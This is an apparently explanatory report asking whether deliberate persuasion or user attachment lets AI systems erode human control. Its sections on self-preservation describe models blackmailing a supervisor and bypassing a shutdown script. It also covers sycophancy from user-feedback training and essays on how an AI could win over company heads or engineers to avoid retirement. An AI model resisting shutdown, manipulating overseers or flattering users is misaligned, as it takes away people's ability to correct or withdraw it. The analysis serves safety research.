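# Deliberate persuasion or user attachment: which way of gaining supporters lets AI systems erode human control?

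## Two ways an AI system can gain human supporters

A supporter of an AI system is a person who spends money, effort or influence to keep it running or to spread it. Most plans for dealing with a faulty or dangerous system end with somebody correcting it or switching it off, which is harder when many people object. A system can gain supporters through *strategic solicitation*, which means deliberately persuading people to help it. It can also gain them through *attachment-based selection*, in which users grow more attached to some systems than to others, so companies keep those systems longer and model new ones on them, without any system planning it. It is an open question which of the two erodes human control over AI more.

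OpenAI's model GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has supplied an example of each way. It ran the chatbot ChatGPT for a long time. Crouse (2025) reported in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* that the entrepreneur Michael Samadi got the idea for the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) from conversations with GPT-4o in the persona of "Maya" (a persona is the character a model presents in conversation). UFAIR says it has three human members and seven AI members, and according to ITC.ua it told The Guardian that the AIs had requested its creation. UFAIR's press release *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) called on the world's media to step in against the deletion of Maya and other personas. It attributed the line "Erasing us without consent is not safety" to Maya, whom it described as a co-founder.

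Other users of GPT-4o describe no request from the model. One user quoted in Fortune (2026) wrote that other models merely say "I love you" and that only GPT-4o made the user feel it, "without saying a word". When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, the user movement #keep4o (2026) campaigned against the decision, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

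Maya's request for a rights group does not by itself establish that the system was pursuing a goal. A chatbot inclined to agree with its user may have made the request because the user's own messages led to it. Her words also reached the public through a press release from a human organisation.

### Strategic solicitation

Strategic solicitation is when an AI system deliberately persuades people to fund, promote, protect or preserve it. Nobody can directly observe a chatbot's intentions, so "deliberately" has to be defined by three signs that an observer could in principle check.

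The system has a goal, in this case its own continuation or spread. Having a goal means that the system's behaviour stays directed at the same result when circumstances change, whether or not the system is conscious. A system with this goal would try to persuade a subscriber who might cancel and an engineer with access to the servers, and it would put little effort into people who can't help it continue or spread.

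The system also uses a model of what the person it addresses wants, believes and is able to do. Software has done a version of this for years. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, predicted what other players intended and fitted its messages to those predictions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that Cicero took first place in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of the players was a machine.

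Finally, the system adjusts to the person's response. If an appeal to fairness fails, it appeals to usefulness instead, or waits a week. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason generative AI carries a new kind of persuasion risk. A system can change its tactics in real time as the user replies, and over a long relationship it can persuade in steps too small to notice.

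A case with only one or two of the marks does not qualify. In autumn 2026 a joke spread on TikTok in which users told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app, then posted its farewell. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes replies that ChatGPT assembled from the dates, events and small shared habits in its memory of the user. A single repost drew more than 14 million views. Such a farewell draws on something like a model of the person, and it may well make leaving harder; one creator captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????" But ChatGPT doesn't request anything or make a second attempt, so there is no sign of a goal.

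An AI system can solicit support honestly. El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decisions. A system that argued truthfully and openly for its own preservation would still be soliciting support, but a rule against manipulation would not prohibit this.

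This definition requires a goal, which makes it narrower than some definitions of AI persuasion. Burtell and Woodside include any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not the system intends it, because they doubt that anyone can tell whether a system intends anything. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that the language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want it to convince him. LaMDA persuaded Lemoine, but nobody has shown that it solicited his support.

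### Attachment-based selection

In attachment-based selection, people keep and copy AI traits more often when those traits make users attached, without any AI system aiming for this. Users can be attached to a model without feeling affection for it. For example, *Save ChatGPT O3*, a petition against OpenAI's plan to retire its o3 model from ChatGPT in August 2026, praises the quality of the model's answers.

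Natural selection can occur without any individual wanting to survive. It requires only that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same conditions in AI, where systems vary through training, replicate through deployment and compete for computing power. Behaviour that leads to more replication can therefore become more common over successive generations, even if no system intends to reproduce.

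Companies release many models, and several versions of each, that vary in manner. Fortune noted that OpenAI's newer models let users pick a tone such as "friendly". A single model can also take on different personas, which users shape through their instructions and, if the chatbot has a memory, through their past conversations.

An AI model can inherit traits from an older one when a developer builds it from the old model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), trains it on the same data, or uses distillation, which trains it on the old model's outputs. A persona can be passed on with less effort, through text that users share. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) manually searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who had begun posting on behalf of a chatbot persona. These people were sharing "seeds", short prompts that bring out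 a similar persona in someone else's chat, and "spores", files that define a particular persona so that it can reappear later, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after its move to GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.

That leaves differences in reproduction, which need more explanation because a company can make a million perfect copies of a model's weights and delete them the next day. Lo and Zhao measure reproduction in computing power. Their individual is an *instance*, a fixed amount of compute sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. A *lineage* is the set of instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, and the offspring are the instances that carry over into the next cycle. So a model reproduces when a company allocates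 more compute to it, or to a successor that behaves like it. When a model is retired, its lineage continues if the new model behaves like the old one.

Differences in growth rate compound over cycles. If one lineage grows by a factor *a* in each cycle and its rival by a factor *b*, the ratio between their sizes changes by a factor of (*a*/*b*)^*k* after *k* cycles. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people reduces a lineage's growth factor by 5 per cent per cycle. After 50 cycles, its size relative to a rival that does not help has fallen to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, of its starting value. The same calculation applies if being less endearing to users reduces a lineage's growth factor by 5 per cent. If each cycle lasts six months, 50 cycles take 25 years, and even halving the weaker lineage's relative size takes nearly seven. Personas that travel as text could turn over much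 faster, perhaps within days or weeks.

People also act as rescuers in Lo and Zhao's model. When a failure or a shutdown hits a whole lineage at once, its recovery depends partly on which instances people choose to restore. Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore helpful and self-serving instances equally often, and reward them equally in normal times, the fastest-growing lineage is one that does not help at all. They do not model attachment, but people who restored the instances they were fond of, whether or not those instances were helpful, would come close to that case.

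A critic commenting on *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to chatbot personas, thinks this process is not natural selection. The critic argues that copying weights introduces no errors, so there are no mutations to select from, and that a model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the weights to improve a score. Companies have no genome either, the critic adds. Another commenter answers that popular models bring their makers money, which the makers spend on training the next models with similar methods and data. The critic is right about copying, but variation enters between training runs and in the texts that define personas, and that is enough for the three conditions to hold. Still, human designers choose much of the variation on purpose. So the process may be *domestication*, in which people control reproduction and choose by traits they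 want, or *blind selection*, in which no one chooses the traits that spread.

*Persona Parasitology* separates the two pathways more sharply than the biology does. It treats what replicates as a pattern of information that can live in models and in people, and the persona as a symptom of that pattern. So a persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence while its pattern spreads at its users' expense. Lopez similarly distinguishes "emergent" parasites, which develop self-perpetuating habits by accident, from "agentic" ones, which perpetuate themselves on purpose, and considers the mostly emergent explanation likelier. That judgement is based on public posts, with few transcripts of the conversations behind them.

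### Who decides whether a system reproduces

For now, people make most of the decisions. Developers have the most influence, since they train the models, choose which one users meet by default and set retirement dates. Paying users have indirect influence through their spending, but it depends on what the company agrees to sell. According to the *Save ChatGPT O3* petition, users could only access o3 after its retirement from ChatGPT by buying separately priced API tokens, which the petitioners say put it out of reach for some subscribers. Regulators can restrict deployment or access to computing power where the law authorizes them to.

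Other people hold copies of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Once thousands of people have a model, its developer can stop supporting it but cannot take the copies back. Lopez expects parasitic personas to persist in open models even if every major laboratory suppresses them in its own.

Some future systems may also have nobody clearly able to control them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets the authorities arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

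A system that solicits support could target whichever of these people matters most at the time, whereas selection has no target and acts through whoever happens to have influence. In practice, these are often customers and the companies that want to keep them.

### What counts as losing control

Human control is the practical ability of people to correct, restrict, replace or switch off an AI system when they judge that they should. A company may have every legal right to delete a model and still lack control, if it concludes that the model should go and cannot carry out that decision. A company that keeps a model because it has come to agree with the model's fans has not lost control.

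Attachment and persuasion also do damage that is easy to mistake for an erosion of human control. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* reports that Austin Gordon died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Harm this grave can happen to a user while the developer keeps every power to change or withdraw the model.

An AI system can influence public opinion without weakening human control over the system. Burtell and Woodside describe a virtual romantic partner that asks its user about a political debate and then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates. Systems like that, talking to millions of people, could quickly shift opinion and perhaps swing an election, but their operator could still switch them off. Influence over opinion threatens control when the opinion is about the system itself and the people who control the system either share it or are afraid to oppose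 those who do.

This report compares the two pathways only by whether people lose the ability to withdraw or correct an AI system. Research on persuasion rarely examines this loss separately. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm, including economic, physical, privacy and autonomy harms, but have no separate entry for being unable to switch off the persuader. Burtell and Woodside warn of a loss of human control, but they mean control over humanity's future, which is much harder to observe than whether a decision to retire a model took effect.

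### The comparison

In theory, the two pathways have opposite strengths. Solicitation adapts within a single conversation, can run in millions of conversations at once, and can target the few people whose decision counts. But it leaves evidence, such as a request or a goal that testing might expose, and laws can forbid conduct that investigators are able to detect. Selection is undirected and needs rounds of release and replacement before it has much effect, but there may be no culprit to find. One reply under *Persona Parasitology* argues that even if developers get good at screening out malicious intent, selection will still favor personas with benign intentions and sincere beliefs that happen to replicate well. Another commenter doubts that selection will matter so much, because an AI system with a good model of its audience can improve its message directly instead of waiting for weaker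 versions to disappear.

There are four main positions on which pathway is the greater threat. The first is that solicitation is, because a capable system can pick the right people and change its approach faster than institutions can respond. The second is that selection is, because it requires no bad intent and the selection pressure remains after people remove any particular system. The third rejects both concerns because people still choose which systems survive, much as breeders choose which animals to keep. The fourth is that selection leads to solicitation, since selecting for whatever wins supporters may eventually produce systems that seek them out.

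## The case that deliberate solicitation is the greater danger

Very few people decide whether an AI system keeps running. At an AI company, it may be a handful of executives and engineers. A system trying to survive would not need a popular movement if it persuaded a few of them at the right time, and it could keep trying until it succeeded.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI system that tries to make a busy politician distrust a longtime adviser. The system has already earned the politician's trust by being right, and it raises its concern about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. A think-tank report, a flood of emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all support this concern, and the system has influenced each of them. When the politician asks for evidence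 on the other side, the system offers the weakest counterarguments it can find. The scenario would be a case of deliberate solicitation if the adviser were an engineer who wanted to withdraw the system.

The essay assumes AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a less capable system could back a "portfolio" of human proxies and put more effort into those who gained influence. The first targets would be the heads of AI companies, because the industry selects people who expect AI to turn out well and because people think highly of things they helped to build. Their companies' models also write code that runs almost everywhere, so one convert at the top could be more useful than thousands of ordinary users. If early attempts failed, the system could wait for a crisis,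 as Lenin did until a war gave him an opportunity.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose persuasion experiments appear below, similarly warn that misaligned systems could persuade the people whose job is to audit them. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a scenario in which an AI takes over through communication, social engineering and long-term planning, though it says nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold.

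### How a system could recruit a supporter

The system would first have to choose whom to approach. To avoid being retired, it might approach the executive who approves the decision, an engineer who could copy the model's weights, or a large customer whose complaint the company would take seriously. Reaching these people may be harder than persuading them, because identity checks and platform rules make it difficult for a stranger to contact them. An assistant that an AI company uses internally has easier access, because it already talks to its own developers every day.

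Next, the system needs to learn about the person, including what they value and what they have the power to do. Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns this step, though experiments support that worry less than one might expect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant moving towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over human opponents was too small to distinguish from chance.

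The paper originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but an *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. In the corrected comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data, the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). The experiment was small enough to have missed a real effect, so it doesn't settle whether personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive.

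*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that comes closer to settling whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 points on average, while the better prompts produced total effects of around 10 points. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's messages.

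The models in these experiments had only questionnaire answers and a few stated opinions to work with. An assistant that has handled someone's email for a year would know far more. In *Tailored to you*, a study a little closer to that situation, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some of the models remembered earlier sessions, some had answers from a long survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the model, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated contact than on personal information. That fits the LessWrong essays quite well, since their arguments rely much more on trust built over months than on clever profiling.

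The evidence is stronger for the appeal itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. The groups included ordinary online workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 8.2 points further than the online workers. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect was above the models' average. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results "definitive".

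Superhuman persuasion already exists in text conversations. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* had guessed that it would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution shaped the human mind for persuading other people.

The models were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

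An AI system arguing its own case could make many claims about its test results, its loyal users and the cost of replacing it. An executive who gave it fifteen minutes might find many of these claims hard to check, though they would have much less influence on one who only skims the first paragraph of each message.

The appeal could also work without manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third read information cards, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given hidden goals. One version of the model was instructed to use techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. On questions of public policy, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first version's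 replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's. Both versions persuaded more people than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. So a system that argued its case fairly openly might persuade people about as well as one that used manipulative techniques.

Results varied by subject, though. In conversations about health supplements, the version without manipulation instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models ranked consistently across policy issues, which suggests a general skill, but it tested only two issues. None of these experiments had a model argue for its own survival, which may make people more suspicious of its motives or more sympathetic.

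If the first appeal fails, the system can adjust. Hackenburg and colleagues built a simple version of this in their study of 19 models. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

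A popular chatbot has vastly more conversations to learn from than a human persuader does, and it can hold them all at once. But it can use what it learns from one person's refusal in other conversations only if the developer trains on that refusal or the chatbot's copies share a memory. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* therefore advises governments against large memory banks shared by many copies of the same model.

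### From sympathy to action

A change of opinion threatens human control only once somebody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, and a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. After conversations of about seven minutes, the share who signed exceeded the control group's by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

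The conditions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and across models and strategies the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Packing a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques and choose among them during the conversation, which is close to what a system soliciting support would do.

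The models produced action mostly among people who already agreed, although they changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed. A system looking for donors or campaigners should therefore start with its existing supporters. Changing a hostile executive's opinion would be harder to turn into action.

The actions in this study took little effort, and the evidence gets weaker for actions that take more. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Nobody in any of these experiments risked a job or broke a rule, as an engineer would have to do to secretly copy a model's weights.

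Persuasion has a clearer effect on small donations. In their last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

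Being likeable may not be enough for an AI system to win support. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on charitable giving that varied an AI agent's emotional language and personality. The changes affected how much people trusted the agent and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently affect donations. This gives some support to the view that solicitation is the greater danger, since it suggests that a system has to ask well. But the donors had only just met the agent, so the results are weak evidence about people who have talked to the same chatbot for a year.

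Most of the effect also wears off. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the later study with expert persuaders, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the Save the Children appeal, Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

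How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the system needs its supporters to do. An executive who delays the system's retirement has to be persuaded only on the day of the decision, and an engineer who copies the weights can't undo that by changing their mind later. Someone who pays for a server every month has to stay persuaded for longer. But the experiments tested single conversations with strangers, and a chatbot in daily use could make its case again whenever support began to weaken.

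### Whether institutions would push back

Persuasive people have always tried to influence the powerful, and institutions have mostly coped. One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AI systems to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust such advisers too much, but this has not destroyed any democracies. The commenter also expects AI developers to control what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious, which would cover much of what a system might say in its own defence.

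The essay's author replies that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of their own thinking. An AI assistant would also summarise the documents, filter the messages and brief the staff. A politician who wanted to check the assistant's claims would be using information the assistant had selected.

The commenter accepts that people may be tempted to defer to such a system on every question of strategy, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. The distinction affects the comparison with attachment-based selection. If officials keep a system because it is useful and stop checking its advice, they may lose control even though the system solicited nothing. Such a case would support the argument about solicitation only if the system used their trust to keep itself running.

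*Slightly super persuasion will do* reports a broader objection from its author's friend, that power has something like an efficient market in which rivals notice an unusual bid for influence and resist it. People also adapt to new tricks, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. The author answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all overcame this resistance, and that a system backing many proxies could lose most of them and still succeed.

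The examples show that rivals can fail, but they leave out the many ambitious people who got nowhere, so they don't show that a planner can reliably make rivals fail. An AI system also has a weakness that none of these men had, since its developer can retrain it as soon as anyone notices what it is doing. The system therefore has to hide its plan or win over the developer early, which is presumably why the essay starts with the heads of AI companies.

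### Evidence that models try to preserve themselves

The persuasion experiments show that models can win people over when instructed to. Deliberate solicitation also requires a system to pursue its own continuation. The classic reason to expect this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to pursue it.

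*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a formal argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Suppose people will press a shutdown button with probability *g* if the system does nothing, and with a lower probability *f* if it intervenes. Winning over the people in charge would be one way to intervene. Let *P* be the prospects the system expects after a shutdown and *U* those it expects otherwise. Its chance of *U* is 1 − *g* if it does nothing and 1 − *f* if it intervenes. Because *f* is lower than *g*, intervening makes *U* more likely, so a system that prefers *U* to *P* will prefer to intervene.

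The proof assumes that the system doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. A system that disliked influencing the decision could leave the button alone even if it preferred to keep running. Thorstad makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation can conflict with some of them. So the theory is a reason to look for self-preservation in real systems, but it can't show that they have it.

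The best-known test involved Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model read fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models from several developers and saw similar behaviour in many of them.

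Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes behavior closer to solicitation than blackmail, which is coercion. According to the card, the model strongly preferred gentler methods when it had them, such as emailing the people with authority over its future to plead that they spare it. The testers had designed the blackmail scenario to leave it no such option.

In a simpler test described by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers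 added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

### The role-play objection

Sceptics think these results show role-play or confusion. A model given a story with a deadline and a compromising secret may continue it the way such stories usually go. In the maths test, the models were warned that something would interrupt their task, and nobody had told them clearly whether finishing the task mattered more than allowing the interruption.

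A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supports the sceptics. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance to shutdown disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more on hearing that.

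Those who take the tests seriously reply that role-play can still do damage. An executive may act on a moving plea even if the model was role-playing when it wrote it, and a model that blackmails someone because the story seems to call for it has still blackmailed them. Lynch and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test, which is some evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along.

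Another reply is that developers can't be sure what their training will produce. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for training datasets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour in models trained on them. The search found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of datasets could predict a side effect 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

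Ye and colleagues were looking for such datasets, so their count doesn't show how often developers use one by accident. They do cite one accidental case, in which a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest after its release.

On balance, the sceptics have the better explanation of the maths test. If the models had the kind of goal that deliberate solicitation requires, their resistance should have survived a change in the instructions, and it mostly didn't. The pleas and the blackmail are harder to explain away, but they come from scenarios that testers designed to provoke them. Today's models are already persuasive enough to worry about, but there is much less evidence that they have a goal of gaining supporters.

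### Systems that have asked for money or protection

A model can solicit support without a goal of its own if a person gives it one or builds a character that has one. In 2024 the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey ran a chatbot called Truth Terminal on the social network X, where it posted about wanting money and its own hardware. The investor Marc Andreessen talked to it and sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October a stranger launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on an obscene joke religion the bot had been posting about. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, and within weeks the total value of the coins passed a billion dollars.

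This is probably the clearest case of an AI system asking the public for money and getting it. Yet Ayrey had trained the model on material he chose, reviewed its posts before they went out and kept control of its funds. Andreessen described his money as a research grant and knew that a person was running the project. The market in GOAT also attracted speculators who hoped to sell at a profit and didn't need to care whether Truth Terminal survived.

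Maya, the GPT-4o persona at UFAIR, asked for protection instead of money, and its appeal also reached the public through people. Ayrey and UFAIR's human members could each have withheld the appeal, so neither case shows what a system would do if it chose its own audience and nobody reviewed its messages.

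## The case that selection through attachment is the greater danger

Unlike solicitation, attachment-based selection could make models harder to withdraw even if all of them were indifferent to being switched off. The models don't have to be especially capable, and the process can affect every chatbot on the market at once, since every company wants its users to come back. Testing a model for hidden intentions won't reveal this process, and a company that corrects one model still has the same reasons to prefer the next one that users like.

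### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates the argument with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. The fluke makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Flukes that affected ants this way left more offspring, so the behaviour spread without any fluke planning it. Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish", meaning only that it spreads the organism's own information, often at the expense of others.

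The same can happen with software. Suppose a company has one AI system that it can easily switch off and another that it has built into its daily operations. It will probably switch off the first one sooner, so the second is more likely to survive and influence later designs. A system can also become hard to switch off because people rely on it for their wellbeing. Hendrycks also expects some AI agents to talk their overseers out of deactivating them, but the argument doesn't depend on this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and warns that AI systems could become embedded in society and gain influence that people can't reverse.

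A careful developer can't prevent this alone. If its systems are easy to give up, rivals may take its customers by building ones that aren't. Hendrycks sees a precedent in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which produces better-performing systems whose decisions are much harder to explain. This shows that competition can outweigh safety, although those developers were competing on performance rather than for users' affection.

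Hendrycks bases the move from biology to AI on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes over time. Let *z* be how strongly a model makes its users attached, and let *w* be how much computing power its successors receive in the next cycle of training and release. If *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* across all models, then the change in average attachment over one cycle is

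Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection between models. It is positive if the models that users are more attached to also get more computing power for their successors. The other term measures change within each line of models, where Δ*z* is the difference between a model and its successor, and gives more weight to lines that grow faster. A developer that makes its next model less endearing makes Δ*z* negative for that line. But as long as endearing models attract more use, the covariance stays positive, and selection pushes attachment up again in the next cycle.

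Selection for warmth may be weak. Suppose two models have equal computing power and score 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale of warmth, and the warmer model's successors get 10 per cent more computing power than the other's. If the successors are as warm as their predecessors, average warmth, weighted by computing power, rises only from 5 to about 5.05.

The main reply to Hendrycks is that customers usually choose products that serve them well, so selection could make AI systems better for people. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer largely because it worked better. But people can spot a broken web page more easily than a flattering answer that has served them badly. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by only appearing useful, and that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they believe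 is true. Hendrycks also accepts that companies and countries could coordinate to stop this kind of selection, but thinks the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

### Who does the selecting

Selection for attachment can happen while a company trains a model, when it decides which version to release, and when users decide which chatbot to use.

In training, a model writes answers, the company scores them with *reward signals*, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals come from users, who click thumbs up or thumbs down or pick the better of two answers. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT asked users to compare answers millions of times a day, and that training on their choices accounted for much of GPT-4o's success with people. Yet prerelease versions trained heavily on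 these signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers set the weight of user signals without choosing which habits the model learns in order to score well.

A company's managers select which version to release. They can A/B test a few candidates by giving them to small groups of users and comparing the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company pays attention to return visits because people come back to a useful product. People also come back to a product they are attached to, and nobody can tell from the number of visits which reason brought them back. Still, managers can consider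 other evidence before they choose, so this stage is closer to domestication than training is.

Users select between chatbots through many small choices about which one to open or pay for, and nobody decides the overall result. These choices also affect how companies train their models. In December 2025 AP reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" as competition from Google increased, telling staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation and to delay other products. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman's memo referred to user signals like those that had made GPT-4o popular.

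### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this kind of selection. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

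Testing didn't stop the release, partly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

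Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, add that return visits played a part. Engineers had narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH then stood out in A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

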